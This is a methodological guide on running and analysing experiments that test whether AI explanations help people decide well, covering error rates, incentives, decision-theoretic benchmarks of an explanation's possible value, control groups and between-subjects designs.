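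A study can use tasks where participants are able to check the AI's answer or tasks where they aren't, depending on how the AI will be used. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule may have no practical way to check the answer, whereas a pharmacist can look up an AI's warning about two drugs. Participants should have the same knowledge, time and reference material as the eventual users. Researchers can also ask participants before each case whether they could solve it alone, and report results separately for the cases they said they could solve and those they said they couldn't.

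Researchers can detect a bad match between task and participants in the data. If participants without AI already get nearly everything right, the task is too easy to show a benefit. If participants who see only the AI's prediction accept right and wrong answers equally often, they can't check the answers, and the results will not apply to users who can.

### How often the AI should be wrong

To measure overreliance, researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong. Someone who decides 20 cases will see one mistake, on average, if the AI is right 95% of the time, and ten if it is right half the time. Palod and colleagues chose 50% accuracy because with a nearly perfect AI, even people who accept every answer appear to judge well.

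Other researchers have made the AI more accurate. Cohen and colleagues set its accuracy at 60% in their comparisons between groups, and the experiment with plates of food used 75%. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), a study of meal planning for diabetes, the AI was right in 77.5% of 2,160 decisions and wrong in the other 486, an average of 4.5 per participant. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose 80% because people working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot tests. If the AI is much better than the participants, an explanation can raise their scores just by making them trust it blindly.

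The last option is to keep the AI's error rate at or near its rate in real use. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, wanted a realistic classifier, so they showed each participant 14 images with at most one mistake. This avoids exaggerating the problem, but researchers can learn little about how a person handles mistakes from just one, so the study needs many more participants or cases.

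Researchers who raise the error rate can reweight their results afterwards:

1. Calculate the share of right decisions separately for cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice.
2. Multiply the first share by the AI's real accuracy and the second by its real error rate.
3. Add the two products.

The table applies this to two experiments by Cohen and colleagues, assuming the AI is right 90% of the time in real use. The last column is therefore calculated rather than observed.

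| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI 60% accurate | Overall, AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law-school questions** | | | | |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| With written rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| **Visual puzzles** | | | | |
| With written rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 77.4% |
| With a probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 72.0% |
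| **Copying every AI answer** | 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |

On the law-school questions, the rationale helps at both error rates. In the experiment, it added 24 points, 8 of which came from cases in which the AI was wrong. With a 90% accurate AI, it would add 26 points, but only 2 would come from such cases. People who read the rationales did better than the AI in the experiment, but with a 90% accurate AI they would do worse than someone who copied every AI answer.

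On the puzzles, which format does better depends on the AI's error rate. Probabilities do better when the AI is 60% accurate and rationales do better when it is 90% accurate, with the switch at about 72%. A researcher could therefore determine which format appears better by choosing the error rate. These results do not show that either format is better, because the differences between the puzzle groups were not statistically significant and the two formats came from different AI models.

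Reweighting also assumes that people treat each answer the same way however often the AI is wrong. This is doubtful, because someone who has just seen four mistakes in ten cases will probably read the next answer more warily than someone who has seen one. If so, the reweighted figures overstate how many mistakes people catch in real use. The best check is to test another group at the real error rate and see whether its members accept correct advice more readily.

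The mistakes should come from the real system if possible. Cohen and colleagues reached 60% by selecting questions, without changing the AI's answers. The questions an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, so poor scores on them don't all reflect overreliance. The comparison between groups is still fair because every group gets the same mix of questions.

### Where the mistakes fall

Two studies with the same error rate can give different results if the mistakes come at different times. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals to people with and without university training in entomology. The AI named 19 correctly. Half of the participants saw its correct answers first, and half saw its mistakes first.

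Experts who saw the mistakes first had little trust in the AI, even after it improved. Only 8 of these 27 experts said their trust had risen. Of the 28 experts who saw the correct answers first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen. The order made no significant difference to novices, who overestimated the AI's accuracy either way, probably because they couldn't recognise its mistakes.

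These results were trust ratings, but a later experiment by Nourani's group found an effect on decisions, according to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). People who saw the AI's strengths first made significantly more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer but underestimated the AI.

The evidence on the timing of errors is mixed. Freel and colleagues cite one robot study in which late failures damaged trust more than early ones, and another in which severe early errors did more damage. In a student experiment summarised by the Berlin University Alliance, people trusted an AI more if its error came early, but the timing did not significantly affect how closely they followed its advice. So early mistakes can change later reliance, but nobody can safely predict in which direction.

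The simplest precaution is to shuffle the cases separately for each participant. Vasconcelos and colleagues placed six AI mistakes at random among 30 mazes. They also spread the mistakes over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. If every participant sees the same order, the groups are still comparable, but the result may hold only for that order. Plotting acceptance against position in the session will show whether reliance drifted.

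Practice rounds need the same care because they give participants their first impression of the AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), researchers let people inspect an AI's weaknesses before the task and warned that this might make them rely on it too little.

### Who takes part, and what they are paid for

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation, mainly because checking an AI's answer requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a heatmap on a prostate scan is useful only to someone who can identify the prostate. Lay people are the right participants for a product aimed at the public, and for general questions such as whether easier checking reduces overreliance. On an expert task, they may accept wrong answers that an expert would spot. Experts are scarce, so the usual risk in studying them is having too few participants to detect an effect.

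Pay affects how carefully people check the AI's advice. In the maze experiments, the larger bonus reduced overreliance. Participants on a flat fee have little reason to read an explanation, so their results may exaggerate overreliance in a workplace where mistakes have serious consequences. A generous bonus may understate it, because few workers are paid extra to keep checking carefully through a long day of cases. A moderate bonus for each correct decision is a reasonable compromise, and Palod and colleagues paid $0.25. The bonus should never reward agreement with the AI. If many participants decide faster than anyone could read the explanation, the incentive was too weak.

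Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants after each case if they were right. Feedback lets people learn when to rely on the AI, but the results then combine the effect of this learning with the effect of the explanation. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback generally raised trust and performance over time. But when people had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they would have, their trust fell on the next case, and their performance tended to suffer. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during practice, so that opinions of the AI would not shift during the test. Feedback after every case makes sense if users will get it too, as weather forecasters do, but is otherwise better left out.

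### Real or researcher-written explanations

Explanations written by researchers are easier to control. They can be the same length for every case and can make each mistake visible, as the paths through walls did. A study that uses them shows what a good explanation could achieve, but not what a product's explanations achieve, since a real system may explain its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones.

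If Cohen and colleagues had tested only the rationales written by experts, they would have missed most of the benefit of the language model's rationales. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system should therefore test the explanations it produces, including the bad ones, and should not drop cases because the explanation looks odd. Explanations change when developers update the model, so researchers should save the exact texts and record the model version.

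### A checklist before recruiting

- Every case has an answer that independent experts accept, or an outcome that will arrive in time.
- Participants can check the AI's answers about as well as real users can, and the researchers have tested this in a pilot.
- Each participant meets several mistakes, and the researchers know the AI's real error rate and will report reweighted results.
- The mistakes are ones the system really makes, in a different random order for each participant.
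- Participants have the knowledge that the real decision requires.
- The bonus rewards correct decisions, and feedback follows the same pattern as in real use.
- The explanations come from the system itself, unless the study asks only what an ideal explanation could do.

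## Working out how much an explanation could help

If a study finds that an explanation made no difference to people's decisions, the explanation may have been poor, or the task may have left it nothing to improve. The result alone doesn't show which. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, makes this criticism of experiments with explanations in general. Positive results are also hard to judge without knowing how much improvement was possible. A two-point gain in accuracy is a much better result if only three points were available than if twenty were.

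Jessica Hullman, Jason Hartline, Ziyang Guo and their colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, have developed a way to calculate how much improvement in decisions is possible. They started with charts in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which compared people who read charts with an imaginary reader who uses the same information perfectly. The comparison also works for explanations, and researchers can do most of it before they recruit participants.

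### What an ideal decision-maker would earn

The calculation requires the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take, the payoff for each action in each state, the information the person sees, and how often that information occurs with each state. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without it, 50 for carrying it on a dry day, and none otherwise.

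Suppose it rains on 30% of days (the probabilities here are invented). Someone who knows only this should leave the umbrella at home. She then loses 30 points a day on average, compared with 35 if she always carries it. Now suppose half of all mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 54% of cloudy days and 6% of clear ones. If she carries the umbrella only on cloudy days, she loses an average of 14.5 points a day. Looking at the sky therefore saves her 15.5 points a day.

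In general form:

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

Value of information = R(V) − R(∅)

Here *s* is a state, *a* is an action, *u(a, s)* is the payoff for that action in that state, and *p(s)* is how often the state occurs. *V* is the information, and *v* is one value it can take, such as a cloudy sky. *p(v)* is how often *v* occurs, and *p(s | v)* is the probability of the state once the person has seen *v*. Σ means summing over all possibilities, and *max* means taking the action with the highest average payoff.

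The *rational baseline*, R(∅), is the most that anyone could earn on average without the information *V*, and the *rational benchmark*, R(V), is the most they could earn on average with it. If people state probabilities instead of choosing actions, a proper scoring rule can serve as the payoff. The most that an explanation *Z* can add to the AI's answer *Y* is R(Y, Z) − R(Y).

### A flaw that gives the AI away

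Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. Its explanation shows a visible flaw, such as a contradiction, in half of its wrong cases and a tenth of its right ones. The person earns one point for each right decision and knows nothing else about the case. In 100 cases, this happens:

| | Flaw visible | No flaw visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 7 | 63 | 70 |
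| **AI wrong** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

When the flaw appears, the AI is wrong in 15 of 22 cases, so the person should give the opposite answer. When it doesn't appear, the AI is right in 63 of 78 cases, so she should follow it. Overriding the AI whenever the flaw appears gives an accuracy of 63% + 15% = 78%. No other rule does better, so the explanation can add at most 8 points to the 70% accuracy of always following the AI.

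The same calculation works for other numbers. If *q* is the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of wrong answers with a flaw in the explanation and *r* the share of right answers with one, then overriding the AI on every flaw changes accuracy by (1 − q) × w − q × r. This is the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled. If flaws are equally common in right and wrong cases, the explanation can add nothing. For example, if the AI gets 70 of 100 answers right and 30% of both right and wrong answers have a flaw, overriding would correct 9 answers and spoil 21, so an ideal decision-maker would ignore the flaws.

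Even when flaws are more common in wrong answers, an explanation may not help. The next table uses the original flaw rates (half of wrong answers, a tenth of right ones) and varies only the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes caught per 100 cases | Right answers lost | Most the explanation can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 14 points |
| 70% | 15 | 7 | 8 points |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 points |
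| 90% | 5 | 9 | Nothing |

When the AI is more than about 83% accurate, the flaw is no longer worth acting on, because most flawed explanations accompany correct answers. Researchers who raise the AI's error rate to see more mistakes therefore also give the explanation more room to help than it would have in real use.

These figures also help interpret a result. If people score 70% when they see only the AI's answer and 72% when they also see the explanation, the explanation produced a quarter of the gain it could have. But suppose people without the explanation score only 64% because they sometimes overrule good advice. An explanation could then raise their score by 14 points, and they could have gained 6 of those just by following the AI. Telling people how accurate the AI is might achieve as much with less effort.

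With more than two possible answers, the ceiling is usually lower, because rejecting a wrong answer does not identify the right one. Knowing about a flaw in the AI's reasoning also helps only when combined with the AI's answer. If yes and no are equally common and flaws appear equally often with either, someone told only that the reasoning was flawed learns nothing about the question. Guo and colleagues give a clearer example, in which two coin flips together determine the outcome but neither is informative alone. An explanation's value should therefore be assessed together with the advice it accompanies.

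The flaw in this example is worth 8 points, even though it misses half of the mistakes and casts doubt on some right answers. It does not let anyone verify the AI's answer, which Fok and Weld think a useful explanation must do. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object to Fok and Weld on similar grounds, pointing out that a sign of the AI's unreliability can help by steering people towards their own knowledge. A statistical hint can be enough, though verification is probably still the surest way for an explanation to help.

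### When the user already has the information

The person in the flaw example saw nothing except the AI's answer and its explanation. A dermatologist also has the photograph, from which the AI worked out both. Guo and colleagues prove that in this situation an ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation. In symbols, R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y), where *X* is everything the user can see about the case, including all of the AI's inputs. The argument has three steps:

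1. The software computes the explanation from the photograph and the AI's answer, so anyone who has both could in principle compute it again.
2. Seeing the explanation therefore changes none of the probabilities: p(s | x, y, z) = p(s | x, y).
3. With the same probabilities, the same action is best, and it earns the same payoff.

This rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines one signal as a *garbling* of another if a procedure can produce the first from the second without any further knowledge of the true state. By Blackwell's theorem, every ideal decision-maker, whatever her payoffs, does at least as well with the original signal as with the garbling. By the same logic, the AI's answer itself adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who can see all of the AI's inputs.

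The result does not apply if the AI used data the user cannot see, such as a blood test missing from her screen, because an explanation that mentions the test gives her new information.

More importantly, the ideal reasoner, unlike a dermatologist, notices every detail of the photograph and knows exactly how often lesions with those details are melanomas. An explanation computed from the photograph can therefore help a clinician only by easing some human limit. For example, an outline may draw her eye to black dots at the edge of the lesion that she had overlooked. Or she may be too rushed to weigh everything she sees, and use the explanation to check quickly whether the AI's reasons match her own. Someone who knows nothing about either skin lesions or the AI's record can't benefit in either of these ways. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation would help such a person only if it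 directly conveyed something about the true answer, such as how likely the AI is to be right.

An explanation is meant to help people use what is in front of them, so the natural ceiling is the payoff an ideal reasoner could get from *X*. Guo and colleagues compare several quantities with this ceiling. In the table, *A* is the decision people make without the explanation, and R(A) is the payoff an ideal reasoner would get from seeing only that decision and knowing how often such decisions are right. *B* is the average payoff that real participants get.

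| Quantity | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Room in the task | R(X) − R(∅) | If this is small, no explanation can help much |
| Information in the explanation alone | R(Z) − R(∅) | Compares kinds of explanation before anyone uses them |
| Room that people leave | R(X) − R(A) | If this is small, people already use most of what they see |
| News in the explanation | R(A, Z) − R(A) | Shows whether the explanation contains anything people had not used |
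| Observed effect | B with explanation − B without | The result of the experiment |

The first quantity depends only on the task, so researchers can reject an unsuitable task before they build an explanation. They can then estimate *A* from a pilot study without explanations. In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive test. She earns 1 if the test finds disease, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 for not testing. The estimated room for improvement in the task was 0.12, about a quarter of the baseline. Feature weights alone or similar cases alone could provide much less than this, so a doctor would still have to get most of the benefit from the chest X-ray itself.

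### Published studies seen again

*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies these measures to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative.

Explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on the hotel reviews, but on the book and beer reviews the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The calculation suggests a reason for the difference. People were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Most people can already tell whether a book or beer review is positive or negative, and the explanations added almost no information that they had not already used. If the researchers had done the calculation first, they could have predicted the null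 result and chosen another task.

Much of the gain on the hotel reviews most likely came from people accepting the AI's answers more often, whether or not they had good reason to. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI added 10 points, but highlighting random words, which gives no information about whether a review is fake, added 7, and the two confidence intervals overlap. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same experiment and found that copying all the AI's answers would have beaten every group of participants. Accuracy was also higher in the conditions where participants accepted the AI's answers more often.

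The two papers also give different impressions of how much decisions could improve, because they use different baselines. The 2025 paper's baseline is a person who knows only how common fake reviews are, which leaves a lot to gain. The 2024 paper uses the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the human, and finds that even an ideal decision-maker choosing between their answers could barely improve on the AI. Always following the AI is the better baseline for a study of whether explanations improve on advice without explanations.

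The 2024 paper also shows how to find out where people lost points. It defines Rᵐ as the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but picks the right occasions. The total shortfall then splits in two:

R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B)

*Reliance loss*, R − Rᵐ, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss*, Rᵐ − B, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R(∅) puts results from different studies on a common scale.

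Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which Bansal's team gave people law-school admission questions and help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not significantly improved performance, and Bansal's team suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Warning participants to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, because they needed a way to recognise which of its answers were wrong.

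People can see an AI's predictions and still leave much of their value unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the available value, and people's unaided judgements held about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements still held only about 30%. An explanation therefore had plenty of room to help, though it might not have done so.

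### Using the calculation to design an explanation

The same 2025 paper tests whether knowing what people miss can produce a better explanation. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They labelled two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants could not interpret them. One AI used all six features and another used only the four that participants understood, but both were about equally accurate.

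Some participants saw no explanation, some saw feature weights, and some saw feature weights with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people lacked. The researchers chose which features to highlight using estimates they had collected earlier from other people.

With the six-feature AI, participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only its prediction, 5.88 with feature weights and 6.94 with the highlights. Ordinary feature weights therefore added nothing, while the highlights added about one point. With the four-feature AI, which gave people less information they didn't already have, error fell by only 5.31 points with the highlights.

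The researchers created the gap in people's knowledge on purpose, so the experiment does not show that such gaps are common or easy to find. But it does support choosing an AI, and deciding what to explain about it, based on what people don't know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction. A better score on a standard test shows that an AI's answers are more valuable on their own, but a person who takes its advice benefits from what those answers add to her own knowledge.

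### Stating the problem to participants

Even an ideal decision-maker can find the best action only if she knows how actions are scored and how the information relates to the outcome. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should give participants this knowledge before calling their decisions flawed. Of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 concluded that participants' decisions were flawed. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. Another four did not report enough detail to tell.

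Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, and they see its prediction and its "confidence", but they don't know how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure measures. People who also see an explanation follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But participants have no way to work out how likely each flight is to be late, so there is no standard for how much they should rely on the AI. The researchers could solve this by showing a precisely described probability that each prediction is right, or by letting participants first study a sample of past flights and their outcomes.

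The best decision depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. If participants lose more for booking a delayed flight than for turning down a punctual one, they should turn down some flights that will probably be on time. A researcher who scores simple accuracy will count those decisions as mistakes. Hullman and colleagues found that only 7 of the 39 studies scored decisions by the same rule that determined participants' pay.

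Studies that fail this strict demand can still be useful. If researchers randomly assign some people to see an explanation and those people make more correct decisions than the others, the explanation caused the improvement, regardless of what participants knew. Hullman and colleagues accept this. But researchers running such a study can't tell whether either group decided well given what it knew or, if it didn't, why not.

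When participants do have the full problem, they can go wrong in only a few ways. They may start with a wrong idea of how often flights are late, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given what they believe. Asking them for the probability of a delay as well as a booking decision helps to separate bad choices from the other errors. They may also have misunderstood the instructions, which could look like any of these errors.

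### Objections and replies

Hullman and her colleagues use the benchmark as a ceiling on how well people could do, not as a prediction of how they will behave. It assumes someone who knows the probabilities, such as that half of an AI's wrong suggestions come with a visible flaw. A real ward manager isn't told this, but the ceiling still applies to her however she thinks. If the ceiling is low, researchers may not need to run a study. If it is high and participants fall far short, researchers can investigate why.

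This reply is sound, but it makes the method better at ruling out explanations than at showing that they would help. If reaching the ceiling requires knowledge no user will ever have, the ceiling is a weak reason to expect a benefit. Researchers can make the ceiling more realistic by calculating what an ideal reasoner would earn after seeing only the training examples that participants saw.

People may also know things that are not in the data, such as a patient's manner in the consulting room. Researchers can test for this by adding people's first decisions to the AI's inputs. If the benchmark rises, people know something that the AI does not, and the higher figure is the correct upper limit.

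The benchmark is harder to estimate in practice than in the umbrella example. No two photographs are identical, so a naive calculation treats each one as a separate signal, matches it to its known outcome and gives the ideal reasoner a perfect score. To avoid this, researchers group similar cases and check the result on held-out cases. But grouping discards detail, so the estimate may be too low, and a person who sees the full photograph could in principle beat it. The estimates are therefore better for distinguishing large from small room for improvement than for scoring an explanation precisely.

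Payoffs are often disputed as well. Doctors, for example, may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a younger and an older patient. These weights can determine whether an explanation has any value. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of the cases where it calls a patient healthy, and flaws appear in half of its wrong explanations and a tenth of its right ones. For every 100 patients it calls healthy, following the AI misses 10 illnesses, while overriding it on every flaw misses 5 and raises 9 false alarms. If both errors count equally, overriding does more harm than following the AI, so the flaws are worth nothing as a signal. If a missed illness counts three times as much as a false alarm, overriding reduces the loss from 30 points to 24, so the explanations are worth 6 points per 100 patients.

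*Explanations are a Means to an End* deals with this by repeating the calculation for many payoffs. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat an illness, payoffs affect the choice only by determining how probable the illness must be for treatment to be worthwhile, so researchers can try every such threshold. If one explanation is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, an ideal reasoner would do at least as well with it whatever her payoffs. Often each explanation will be better at some thresholds, and researchers should then report which explanation is better at which thresholds.

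The paper also suggests reporting the lowest value across all thresholds. Researchers who do so should limit the range to thresholds that someone would defend. At the extremes, a person would treat everyone or no one regardless of the evidence, so including those thresholds would always make the lowest value zero.

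## Comparison groups and between-subjects designs

To measure how much an explanation adds in practice, rather than the most it could add, researchers have to compare people who saw the explanation with people who didn't. The result depends heavily on what the second group saw instead.

### What each comparison shows

Researchers can choose from these groups:

- **Person alone:** participants decide without any AI.
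- **Prediction-only advice:** they see the AI's answer and nothing else from it.
- **Advice with an explanation:** they see the same answer and the explanation.
- **Advice with an empty explanation:** they see the same answer and a text of equal length that gives no real reason for it.
- **AI alone:** nobody takes part, and the researchers score the AI's own answers on the same cases.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
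|---|---|
| Prediction-only advice against person alone | The value of the AI's answer, plus any effect of believing that one has help |
| Explanation against person alone | The answer and the explanation together |
| Explanation against prediction-only advice | What the explanation adds |
| Explanation against empty explanation | What the content of the explanation adds |
| Empty explanation against prediction-only advice | What any text of that length adds, whatever it says |
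| Any group against AI alone | Whether people improve on the AI's answers or make them worse |

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study must compare people who see an AI's prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, shows how misleading a comparison with unaided people can be. The researchers divided 300 people into six groups of 50. Three groups judged from census data whether a person's income was high or low, and three judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a short rule explaining it.

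On the income task, people with explanations were clearly more accurate than people working alone (p < 0.001), but people who saw only the prediction also beat those working alone (p < 0.01). The difference between the two groups with AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Without a prediction-only group, the researchers could have credited the explanations for the improvement. On the reoffending task, no group did clearly better than another. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small benefit.

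People who receive prediction-only advice may outperform unaided people just because they think an AI is helping them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants with a fake AI system performed better and responded faster, even though the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. This is less of a problem when researchers compare explanations with prediction-only advice, since both groups believe they have an AI's help.

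The AI-alone comparison needs no extra participants and can show that people would have done better by copying the AI. Researchers can also score rules for combining the AI's answers with people's. In a puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer, with a probability for each option, to 20 people, who got 60.5% of the puzzles right. A rule that used the AI's answer whenever its most probable option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the participant's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5%. The researchers set the threshold before looking at how participants performed, but they tested the rule on only one small group's answers.

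### What an empty explanation adds to a study

An empty-explanation group is most useful when a study also measures confidence or trust. Eiband and colleagues used one in their food-recommendation experiment. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, used the same three groups with 37 adolescents on a mathematics platform that recommended exercises. Researchers can also use this method to study decisions. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged the size of an error. In every condition they saw the case's features, feature weights and performance figures. One condition added nothing, one added a language model's narrative about the case, and one added the model's narrative about a different case.

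| | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Narrative about another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Narrative about this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |

The empty explanation lets researchers split the total effect into two parts:

Explanation − no explanation = (explanation − empty) + (empty − no explanation)

For confidence, this gives 0.14 = 0.05 + 0.09. Nearly two thirds of the rise appeared even when the narrative was about the wrong case. The total rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the split is much less certain (p = 0.12 for the first part and 0.051 for the second). The paper concludes that both kinds of narrative raised confidence and that they did not differ. The data are compatible with that, but also with the real narratives raising confidence more.

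The differences in accuracy were all small enough to be due to chance. But the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of a right answer with a real narrative could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to more than twice the odds without one. Every participant also saw feature weights, which are themselves a kind of explanation, so the experiment only tested what a narrative adds to feature weights, not what it adds to prediction-only advice.

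Researchers can write an empty explanation from scratch, such as a sentence that only restates the advice, or borrow a real one from another case. A borrowed explanation has the right length and style, but it may mention details that don't fit the case, and participants who notice may distrust the AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that a poor explanation can make people less likely to follow an AI. Their participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not faithfully describe how the AI worked, and a smaller share of this group followed the AI than of the group without explanations. Researchers should therefore pilot an empty explanation to check whether people notice anything odd about it.

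### Why assignment has to be random

Suppose a hospital lets its doctors choose whether to open the AI's explanations. The doctors who open them diagnose 80% of cases correctly, and the others diagnose 72% correctly. The explanations may have helped, or more careful doctors may be the ones who open them. The economist John List sets out the general problem in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (2025). In his terms, the observed difference has two parts:

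Observed difference = effect on those who saw the explanation + selection bias

*Selection bias* is how much better the doctors who opened the explanations would have done than the others even without them. If they would have scored 78% without the explanations, the explanations added 2 points and selection bias accounts for the other 6. Nobody can observe that 78%, because the same doctors can't both see and not see an explanation of the same case at the same moment.

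Random assignment makes selection bias zero on average. A computer randomly assigns each doctor to a condition, so careful doctors are equally likely to end up in either group. With 20 doctors in each group, one group may still perform better by chance, and the statistical analysis has to allow for that.

Random assignment no longer keeps the groups comparable if people drop out for reasons connected with their condition. If long explanations cause the least patient participants to quit, the explanation group will end up more patient than the other group. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group and investigate any large difference.

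Some participants will stay but skip the explanations. List notes that researchers can still measure the effect of assigning people to a condition, but he considers this less interesting than the effect of the treatment itself. For explanations, the effect of assignment is usually more useful, because a developer can put an explanation on the screen but can't make anyone read it. The main analysis should therefore include everyone in the explanation group, even those who skipped the explanations. Leaving them out would also bring back selection bias, since people who read carefully probably decide carefully too.

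### Why each person usually sees one condition

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. This is the more common choice in experimental economics. List cites a survey of two volumes of a leading journal in which 41 of 58 studies used this design. The design's main advantage is that participants can't carry what they learned in one condition into another.

Participants are likely to learn from explanations. A dermatologist who reads an AI's explanations for an hour may discover that it mistakes hairs for the edge of a lesion, and she will still know this when she no longer sees the explanations. In an invented example, half of the participants start with prediction-only advice and half with explanations. Explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, but participants who have already seen them still score 75% without them.

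| | First half of the session | Second half of the session |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction-only advice first** | 70% without explanations | 76% with explanations |
| **Explanations first** | 76% with explanations | 75% without explanations |

Averaged over both orders, participants score 72.5% without explanations and 76% with them. The measured benefit is therefore 3.5 points, although the real benefit is 6. Varying the order like this, called *counterbalancing*, cancels out simple practice or fatigue, which affects both conditions equally. It doesn't help here because people carry over knowledge from the explanations but not from the plain advice. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives the same warning about drug trials in which traces of one drug remain while researchers test the next. In the example, comparing only the first halves of the sessions gives the right answer,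 but that is a between-subjects comparison that discards half the data.

A between-subjects design also makes it harder for participants to guess what the study is about. Greenwald describes a worker whose room becomes brighter and darker during an experiment. She may notice, form a theory about the effect of lighting and act on it. Similarly, a person who gets explanations for the first ten cases and then loses them can easily guess that the researchers are interested in explanations. If she wants to be helpful, she may rate the explained advice more highly. She might also try harder to get the diagnoses right, but she can't raise her accuracy as easily as her ratings.

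A between-subjects design needs more people than a within-subjects design because participants differ in ability, which makes a difference between groups harder to detect. A within-subjects design compares each person with herself. According to Greenwald, a within-subjects study with two conditions often needs fewer than half as many people, and one with four conditions fewer than a quarter.

### Why 9 can seem larger than 221

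A between-subjects design can also make ratings hard to compare. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum reported an experiment in which people rated the size of a number from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated 9 and another rated 221. The first group gave the higher average rating, although presumably nobody in either group thought 9 was larger than 221. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 makes people think of other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 makes them think of three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

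That explanation is probably wrong for these two numbers. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) got the same result with Birnbaum's scale, on which people rated 9 larger than 221 on average (6.10 against 4.51). But the order reversed when people used a slider without numbers (2.61 for 9 against 3.79 for 221), and also when they used a scale from 1 to 1,000. On the original scale, about half of the people rating 9 answered "9", apparently because they treated the range of possible answers as the range of numbers to compare it with.

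Leong and colleagues still found support for Birnbaum's general warning. Using the slider, people who saw "009" rated it smaller than other people rated "9", and people who saw −2 rated it larger than other people rated 2. The minus sign probably reminded people of all the numbers below −2. The slider had no numbers on it to confuse them, so the two groups in each comparison must have been comparing their number with different things.

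People in different conditions may judge an AI against different standards. Someone who sees only its answers may compare it with having no help, while someone who also reads its explanations may compare them with a good colleague's. The second person could then give a lower trust rating even if she relies on the AI more. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the conditions change what people compare the AI with.

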